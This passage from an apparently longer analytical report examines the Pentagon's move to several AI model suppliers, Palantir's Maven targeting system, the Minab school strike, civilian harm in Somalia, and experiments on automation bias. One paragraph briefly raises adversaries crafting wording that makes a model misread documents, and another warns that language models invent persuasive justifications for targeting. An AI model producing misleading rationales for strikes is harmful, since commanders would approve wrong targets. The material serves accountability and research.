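Having several suppliers also improves the Pentagon's bargaining position. A customer is "locked in" when switching suppliers would cost so much that it accepts worse terms to stay. If moving to another model would cost a headquarters $50 million, its current supplier can charge almost $50 million more than an equally good rival without giving the headquarters a financial reason to leave. The supplier loses most of that advantage if the rival's model is already installed and staff know how to use it. The Pentagon has not published the prices, so it is impossible to tell whether it now pays less.

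There is better evidence that the Pentagon bargained over terms. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (16 February 2026), an official acknowledged that rival models were still slightly behind for specialised government work, which weakened the Pentagon's threat to leave. But the Pentagon's hard line with Anthropic also set the tone for its talks with the other three companies. Smaller companies benefited too, as generals and combatant commanders began calling defence AI start-ups, according to Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026).

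Models also have different strengths. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Michael said in March that Claude was particularly good at coding, that xAI was good with "real-time content" and that Gemini benefited from Google's ownership of YouTube. By September he was praising Grok's speed, while a contractor quoted by WDEZ complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. If both are right, a headquarters might use the faster model to find out which aircraft can reach the lorry in twenty minutes, and a more consistent one to read a year of reports about the farmhouse. But Michael was defending the switch and the contractor disliked it, so their impressions are a poor basis for assigning models to tasks.

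Last, having several suppliers protects a military against an outage or an attack. If an enemy finds wording that makes one model misread a captured document, a model from another company may still read it correctly. If a data centre loses power, a model in another one can take over. This works only when the two models don't depend on the same systems. If Maven fails, officers who work through it lose both ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon now depends less on one model company but more on Palantir, which makes Maven.

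The new suppliers bring their own risks, as OpenAI's terms show. Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, runs the safety software around them and can update that software, so it has more day-to-day control than Anthropic had. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. In March, its agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would have needed a new agreement. A military that relies on having several suppliers should therefore check whether each one can take over the work in question.

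More suppliers also give a spy more companies to infiltrate. If each of three companies has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 3 per cent. Having three models limits the damage only if the force can tell which one is compromised and remove it.

### Why switching is slow

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Nearly everything around the model takes longer to change.

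The first step is accreditation, which is official permission to run a piece of software on a particular network. Security staff examine where the software sends data, who can access it and what happens if it fails. This can take months even on unclassified systems. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

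Classified systems have stricter certification requirements. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished in about seven months. Either Saunders was too pessimistic or the department shortened the process, and it isn't clear from public information which is true. If the department shortened the process, it may have left out checks that would have caught faults in the new models.

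The next obstacle is integrating the new model with existing software. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild parts of its software. In the orchard example, a workflow might get the lorry's coordinates from the model and pass them to a program that checks the no-strike list. If the new model writes the coordinates in a different format, the program may reject them or, worse, read them as another place. Testers therefore have to recheck the whole workflow, even if the new model is better.

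Staff habits are harder to replace than software. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the switch from Claude. Staff would keep looking for Claude's usual mistakes while the new model made different ones.

According to the article on WDEZ, some people at the Pentagon were also "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and a chief information officer at a federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. 吳 reports that a former defence official later told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing one is painful once it is built into other systems.

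A military can make switching models easier by preparing in advance. It can require every model to accept requests and return answers in a standard format, and have staff use the second model for real work every week so that they know its faults before they need it. Waldron said defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their systems easier to connect. That should help with integration but will do little about accreditation or staff habits.

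### What several suppliers cost

Every version of every model needs its own tests. Suppose testers check each version on ten targeting tasks, and each company releases a version every two months. They would then run 60 checks a year with one supplier and 180 with three. Hegseth's 30-day deadline and the staff cuts at the testing office already leave little time and few people for this work. Unless the testing budget grows with the number of suppliers, each model will get less scrutiny.

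In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for the large AI companies that supply the Pentagon, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. But the bill's guidance for those companies would be voluntary.

Changing the model can also change the advice. Given the same orchard, one model may rank the lorry first among twelve vehicles and another may rank it sixth. If two headquarters use different models, whether anyone looks closely at the lorry may depend on which headquarters is handling the valley. A new version from a single supplier can cause the same problem, but a force with several suppliers will face it more often. An investigator would need to know which model and version ranked the lorry, so the system would have to record both. A later section covers the measured differences between models.

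Competition may also reward the supplier with the fewest limits. In February OpenAI kept full control over its safety software. In April Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and its contract was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had accepted, but that request could not stop a rival from accepting looser ones.

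Three or four contracts are too few to establish a trend, and companies also face pressure to limit military use. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days, after what Scientific American calls a backlash from staff and the public. Tom's Hardware reports that Google pulled out of a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Still, a company that refuses a military use has much less influence when three others are ready to take the work. Supporters of "any lawful use" will see this as the main benefit of having several suppliers, while those who want developers to set limits will see it as the main drawback.

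### Asking three models the same question

Of the reasons for having several models, cross-checking bears most directly on whether a strike hits the right target. A force could ask models from three companies the same question, such as whether a vehicle in an orchard is a rocket launcher, and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each model gets 10 per cent of such questions wrong.

If the errors are independent, one model's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others will make it. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single model.

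Now suppose that half of each model's error rate comes from a shared cause, such as a type of irrigation rig that all three misidentify as a launcher. This cause makes all three wrong together in 5 per cent of cases. In the other 95 per cent, they err independently at a rate of about 5.3 per cent each, so each model's total error rate is still 10 per cent. The majority is wrong in about 0.8 per cent of those remaining cases. Overall, it is wrong in about 5.8 per cent of cases, double the rate when all errors are independent.

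In the worst case, all three models rely on the same false database entry, which lists the pipe lorry as a launcher. If shared false entries like this one cause all their errors, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single model.

| Where the errors come from | Majority is wrong | Models disagree | All three give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 2.8% | 27% | 0.1% |
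| Half from a shared cause | 5.8% | 14% | 5.0% |
| One false database entry | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The two right-hand columns suggest that, instead of taking a vote among the three models, staff could review every case on which they disagree. If the models' errors were independent, staff would have to review 27 per cent of cases, which is a lot of work, but they would miss only the one case in a thousand in which all three models were wrong. With the false database entry, the models never disagree, so nobody reviews the case. The commander may even feel surer of the target because three models from three companies have confirmed it.

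Real models share many of their errors. Companies train them on much of the same internet text, and some also train on the output of other companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The tests covered general knowledge and screening job applications, so the exact figure can't be applied to targeting. But these findings make the first row of the table a poor assumption for any force that buys three leading models.

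In targeting, shared inputs may matter more than shared training. Three models inside Maven would read the same drone footage and the same database. If the database wrongly lists a farmhouse as empty, a fourth model would read the same entry, but a second drone or a call to someone in the village could reveal the mistake. A force that wants an independent check should therefore give the checking model different evidence, or withhold the first model's answer and the database label until the checking model has assessed the images.

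There is no public sign that the Pentagon cross-checks targets in this way. Michael described models with "different attributes depending on the mission", which means using different models for different jobs. Under that arrangement, a second model would not check the first one's assessment of the lorry.

### How to tell whether targeting is safer

The Pentagon could show that its supply is more secure by switching off one model during an exercise and timing how long staff take to resume work with another. It would have to count targeting mistakes to show that targeting is also safer.

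A good trial would use past cases in which investigators later established what the target was, including some where the database was out of date. One group of staff would use a single model, and a second group would use three. A third group would use a single model and spend the money saved on extra evidence, such as more drone time. All three groups would have the same amount of time. The testers would count how often each group nominated a civilian object, how often it missed a real launcher, and how often all three models were wrong about the same case. Using several suppliers would make targeting safer if the second group nominated fewer civilian objects than the first without missing many more launchers. It would be worth the money for that purpose only if the second group also did at least as well as the third.

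The change from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok offers a rougher test. Maven's records may show how often officers rejected nominations, and how often later reviews found that a strike had hit the wrong target, before and after the change. The Pentagon has not published either figure. The comparison would be imperfect because the targets in Iran also changed over those months, and officers new to a model may reject too few or too many nominations.

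## Whether AI-assisted targeting spares or harms civilians

Supporters of military AI say it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. In November 2026, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

Even if AI makes each strike more accurate, a campaign may kill more civilians. If AI halved the average number of civilian deaths per strike but let a force carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. This is a realistic worry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

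The Iran war so far doesn't support one possible argument for AI-assisted targeting, that hitting more targets early saves civilians by ending a war sooner. Nearly nine months after the opening attack, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

### How often the software is right

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024 and concern computer vision, not language models. Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions such as snow, it reported, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also gives a figure of under 30 per cent for deserts like those of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

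Maven's earliest models did worse. Katrina Manson's book, which Bot Mutiny cites secondhand, puts their accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published newer figures, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the models have improved.

These figures show less about civilian harm than they seem to. "60 per cent" could mean that Maven finds 60 of every 100 launchers, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labels as launchers really are launchers. In the first case, it misses 40 launchers, which endangers the troops under fire but does not cause mistaken strikes on civilians. In the second, 40 of the objects it shows a hurried officer are something else, such as lorries carrying pipes. Neither number is the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, because analysts check the labelled objects before anyone fires.

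Correct detections can also get civilians killed. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies one of the men inside as Barakat, a farm labourer who said he was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

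If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not show the commander who was inside. Without the detection, the three men would probably have driven home.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tried to measure what happened to civilians after Maven arrived in a war. It published the study, by Shabibi, with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. The study compares the two years before Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. It covers strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces, and its death counts are minimums.

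| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths 3.2-fold. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

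The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weaker than the evidence for a rise in the number of strikes. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true share had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is too big to dismiss as chance, but it has other possible causes.

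The most important factor is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Reported strikes then increased dramatically, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. US Africa Command gave its own explanation for the increase, which did not involve AI. It said that Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering better information after raids, which helped identify more targets.

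Africa Command's strike counts help to separate these causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) lists 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in 2019 by March. If nearly all the 2017 strikes came after the rule change, the pace was about four a month from then through 2018, so Maven's arrival in December 2017 made no obvious difference at first. The pace then more than doubled in early 2019. Staff may have needed a year to learn to use Maven, or the rise may have had nothing to do with it.

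None of this clears Maven. It was meant to find more targets more quickly, so strikes would be expected to rise if it worked. Somalia should also have suited the software better than most places, because the Pentagon first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But officials may also have taken less care there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

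Shabibi correctly finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the comparison could hardly have detected such a benefit. If Maven had prevented 20 deaths while the looser rules caused 70, the total would still have risen. The study gives good reason to reject confident claims that AI spared civilians in Somalia, but it offers little support for the claim that AI caused civilian deaths there.

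The study would be harder to repeat for the present campaign. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike is the most closely studied mistake of the war. Teachers had been calling parents to fetch their children, and many parents later said the strike came half an hour or less after the first call.

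Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, replacing an earlier figure of 168. Some outlets still use an earlier, higher count from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers. State media may have reported the earlier total of 168 deaths as the number of children.

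The missiles appear to have worked, but the error was in the choice of target. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the attacker had used highly accurate guided weapons that had not gone astray. Within two weeks, American officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

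### How the school stayed on the list

American databases had listed the school site for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The school stood beside a Guard naval base, and by 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Torpey (2026) reports these details in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

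The military's authoritative target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database, and the people who built the strike plan never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

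Part of the reason may be that few people were looking. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the site already had its walls and painted playground. A careful look at the old images might have been enough, though newer ones would have helped.

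Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that these were ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources blamed senior commanders for the decision and said it led directly to the school strike. Public accounts don't make clear whether the platform was Maven or another program.

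### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon once planned to have specialists look for this kind of error. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for more thorough planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

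Bloomberg's sources said that the department's civilian-protection teams had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that the team at US Central Command had gone from ten people to one. TribLIVE reported that a Central Command spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person was doing this work but gave no other number. A former official told the same outlet that updates to the no-strike lists had stopped after the office responsible lost most of its staff. In July, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

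No member of the civilian-protection teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. It is impossible to say whether a larger team would have caught the mistake, but it could have checked the targets much faster. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets against public maps takes about 167 hours, which is a little over two working days for ten people or about four weeks for one. Planners normally choose fixed sites like this one well before a war, so ten people would probably have had time to check the list, but one person might not have.

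### A recommendation and an approval

According to Bloomberg, planners used Maven to turn a long list of possible targets into a plan for the first day. They entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended first-day target. Work on the list that had once taken hours took minutes. Carrying out more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours also left less time for additional confirmation.

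Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to point out old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why they thought it would. A planner who believes the software has already looked for errors has less reason to check Google Maps, even if that belief is wrong.

A person still had to approve the strike on the Iranian school. Staff would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if anything seemed odd they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this comparison. Doctrine also offers an optional step, target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official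 called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets, but not whether it vetted them.

In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, since nothing public suggests that Maven can launch a missile. The error shows that human approval guarantees little by itself.

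### Human error or too much trust in software

In March, Albergotti published the first detailed account of AI's role. The sources, including former military officials, blamed human analysts, who they said had failed to notice the changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people. The sources also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard compound was a fixed site on a list that staff had compiled over decades.

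Bloomberg's September account, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, describes three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. The first two match the March account. Bloomberg adds that software helped move a fixed site that had long been listed into the first day's targets, and that trust in the software replaced some checking.

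The September account is the better evidence on Maven, because its sources had access to the inquiry and six more months of findings. But they are anonymous too, and officials may prefer to blame a contractor's software for their own commanders' decision. CNN's account of the ignored alerts suggests that the commanders were at fault. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have trusted Maven to catch errors in a record while their superiors dismissed a separate warning that the record was old.

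A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing shows its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir has a fair point about the origin of the error, since the false entry was years older than the war. But a program that recommends targets from a database passes on the database's mistakes, and a recommendation can make an old entry look freshly checked. Palantir and the government therefore both had reason to tell users clearly that Maven was not checking the records.

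It is also uncertain whether the school would have survived without Maven. Planners working by hand would have started from the same false entry and might also have put a Guard naval site on the first day's list. Their slower work would have given someone more chances to notice the error, but people had already missed the change for years. On the public evidence, Maven probably made the mistake harder to catch but did not create it.

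The UN mission assessed what the attacker should have done, regardless of its tools. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to its report, as quoted by Torpey, the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that it was attacking a military target. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but the finding makes it hard to defend the attack by saying that software recommended the target, since the attacker has the duty to verify it.

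The US government has not accepted responsibility. Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, but sources told CNN that the command restricted access to them. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that, as of early July, military leaders had not ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows such an important strike. A defence official said that the investigation was still under way because the mistakes went back years. The investigation remained unpublished in late October.

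No public evidence shows whether anyone used Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, on the Minab file. Claude may have ranked the site, summarised an outdated report about it, or had nothing to do with the strike. Sources also disagree about its wider role in the campaign, which Albergotti describes as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame, but the Pentagon has not released their conclusion.

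### What Central Command changed

Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises that report, describes new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command has also added more public information, such as maps and websites, and tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

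These changes address the right problem, because checking the same database again would have repeated the mistake, while the school's website was independent evidence that could have exposed it. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or whether any would have led to a wrongful strike. If AI can find a school that analysts overlooked, Albergotti's sources were right about what it could do, though nobody seems to have used it that way in February.

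Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases or remove a target by itself. If an analyst rejects a site but nobody corrects its database entry, planners at another headquarters may receive the same false record a year later. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worried that bad intelligence could lead to deadly errors.

Staff also have to investigate the entries that a checking tool flags. If 100 entries on a list of 10,000 were out of date, a good tool might catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 9,900. Staff would then have 575 flags to investigate, of which about one in seven would be a real error. The tool would miss the other 20 outdated entries, and planners might trust those more because they had not been flagged. With few people to investigate, commanders in a hurry will be tempted to dismiss the flags as a group, as they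 reportedly did with the alerts before Minab. The new checks are therefore likely to save more lives if the Pentagon also rebuilds the teams it cut.

### The data that would settle the question

The Pentagon counts some of the civilians it kills. In its latest annual review for Congress, it acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). To measure AI's effect on civilian deaths, researchers would also need to know which strikes used AI, and the military may not keep that information.

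The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI played a part in killing a civilian. An American strike in Iraq killed him in February 2024 when it hit a parked car a few metres away. American forces struck more than 85 targets that night, which Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

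A useful record of each strike would show whether software found, ranked or recommended the target, which version of the model did so, and how old the intelligence was. It would also show how long people spent reviewing the target and what investigators later found at the site. Records of targets that staff rejected matter just as much, because if AI does spare civilians, much of the evidence will be in strikes that never happened because software identified a school.

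With such records, researchers could compare AI-assisted strikes with strikes of the same kind made without AI, under the same rules and in similar places. Planned and fleeting targets would need separate comparisons, since officers may use AI most often when they have the least time. If units adopted Maven at different dates, researchers could also check whether civilian harm from each unit's strikes changed when it began using the software. That would avoid the main weakness of the Somalia study, where the rules changed in the same year.

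Suppose AI reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, which would be a large improvement. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There were only 217 strikes in Somalia across both periods. The Iran campaign is easily large enough, provided that some of its strikes did not use AI and somebody can establish which ones harmed civilians.

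Even the second condition is in dispute. The *New York Times* documented damage to 22 Iranian schools and 17 healthcare sites. Cooper then denied that American munitions had hit any of them except the school in Minab, according to Airwars's (2026) file on one of the other incidents. Independent investigators would need access to weapon fragments, flight records and the sites to test that denial.

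Assessing the Minab strike would require much less evidence. Maven's logs, if the Pentagon kept them, could show when the site was added to the first day's target list, which targets Maven ranked below it, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. Any requests staff made to Claude about the site, and Claude's answers, would show whether the language model played any part in the strike.

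## Whether a human who approves each strike is in control

All three views of military AI depend on what human approval achieves. The Pentagon cites human approval when it argues that suppliers don't need to set limits of their own. Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing is based on the assumption that a person who reviews a model's targets will catch its mistakes. Many who want AI kept out of decisions to kill suspect that the person only signs off on the targets. In September, War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, carried a similar criticism from inside the military: the American idea of the human role rests on unrealistic assumptions about how people will work with advanced AI.

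An approval is a real check if the commander would probably have refused the strike had it been a mistake. This requires the commander to have time to examine the case, the skill to judge it, some information from outside the software that nominated the target, and the freedom to refuse.

### What control requires

The need for independent information is easier to overlook than the need for time, which gets the most attention because it is the easiest to measure. War on the Rocks (2026) uses the term "triage trap" for cases in which the options that software filtered out never reach the commander. This differs from automation bias because the commander never sees the alternatives, rather than seeing and misjudging them. More time does not solve this, because a commander who spends an hour on a file that software assembled still sees only what the software selected.

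Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can lose some of their ability to do it themselves. An analyst who has spent a year relying on AI to search drone footage may no longer recognise an irrigation rig from above.

On paper, most armed forces let people refuse a strike. Mimran, a legal scholar quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, notes that Israeli commanders may disregard the Gospel's recommendations. That right is harder to exercise if a general expects 300 strikes by nightfall, or if approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of explanation.

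### What the experiments found

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Some staff reportedly made an error of omission before the Minab strike. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

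People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI may therefore make people easier to influence. But the figures include changes after both right and wrong advice, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they could see less for themselves.

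Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would settle the matter, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, according to the study's statistical model.

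West Point trains its cadets to work with AI, which may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they correctly identified 77 per cent of the aircraft, against 52 per cent for the civilians, which is close to chance. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

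The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds. This is probably too high, because the study seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to reject. With AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each would have received it about 520 times, and the study counts 516 rounds.

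Serving personnel in Israel showed a clearer reluctance to follow AI. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested their reconstruction of a real targeting system on 2,015 of them in two experiments, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

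In an Australian experiment, AI advice had no statistically significant effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees 12 short film clips each and asked them to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of a computer-vision system, either right or wrong. Whether the person held a rifle or a camera did matter a great deal in one series. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and with only 81 people they might have missed a modest effect.

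These results make it hard to argue that officers automatically obey machines. They are less reassuring about Maven, because the experiments gave people advantages that a targeting officer may lack. The Australians could see the person's hands. The cadets and civilians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The Israeli study measured how willing people were to approve a strike, not how well they spotted mistakes, and a commander can refuse more strikes without getting any better at telling a launcher from a pipe lorry.

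Better software can also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an older model nominates 500 targets and gets 50 wrong, and wary staff catch 40 of those. A newer model gets 10 of 500 wrong, but staff have stopped expecting errors and catch one. Staff then approve ten mistaken targets with the old model and nine with the new one, even though the new model makes a fifth as many errors.

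### Advice with written reasons

None of these experiments used a language model, and there seems to be no published experiment on how often officers or analysts catch a language model's mistakes when they choose targets. The closest work on officers includes *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions, but stated trust may not match behaviour under pressure. It also includes trials, described in Military Strategy Magazine, in which Army staff officers worked with language models and found weaknesses in calculation, geography and memory.

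A language model's mistakes would probably be harder to catch. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. If computer vision labels a lorry "launcher, 71 per cent", the commander can see that the label is uncertain and has a reason to check it. A language model might write that the lorry left a suspect warehouse before dawn, is the right length for a launcher and has parked under trees, where crews usually hide. But a farmer delivering irrigation pipes would also load early, drive a long lorry and park in the shade, so these reasons make the commander more confident without helping to distinguish a launcher from a farmer's lorry.

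If detail makes personnel as willing to act on intelligence from AI as from humans, as the Israeli finding suggests, that is an improvement when the details are true. But if a model supplies equally rich details for a false target, personnel could fail to hesitate when they should. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

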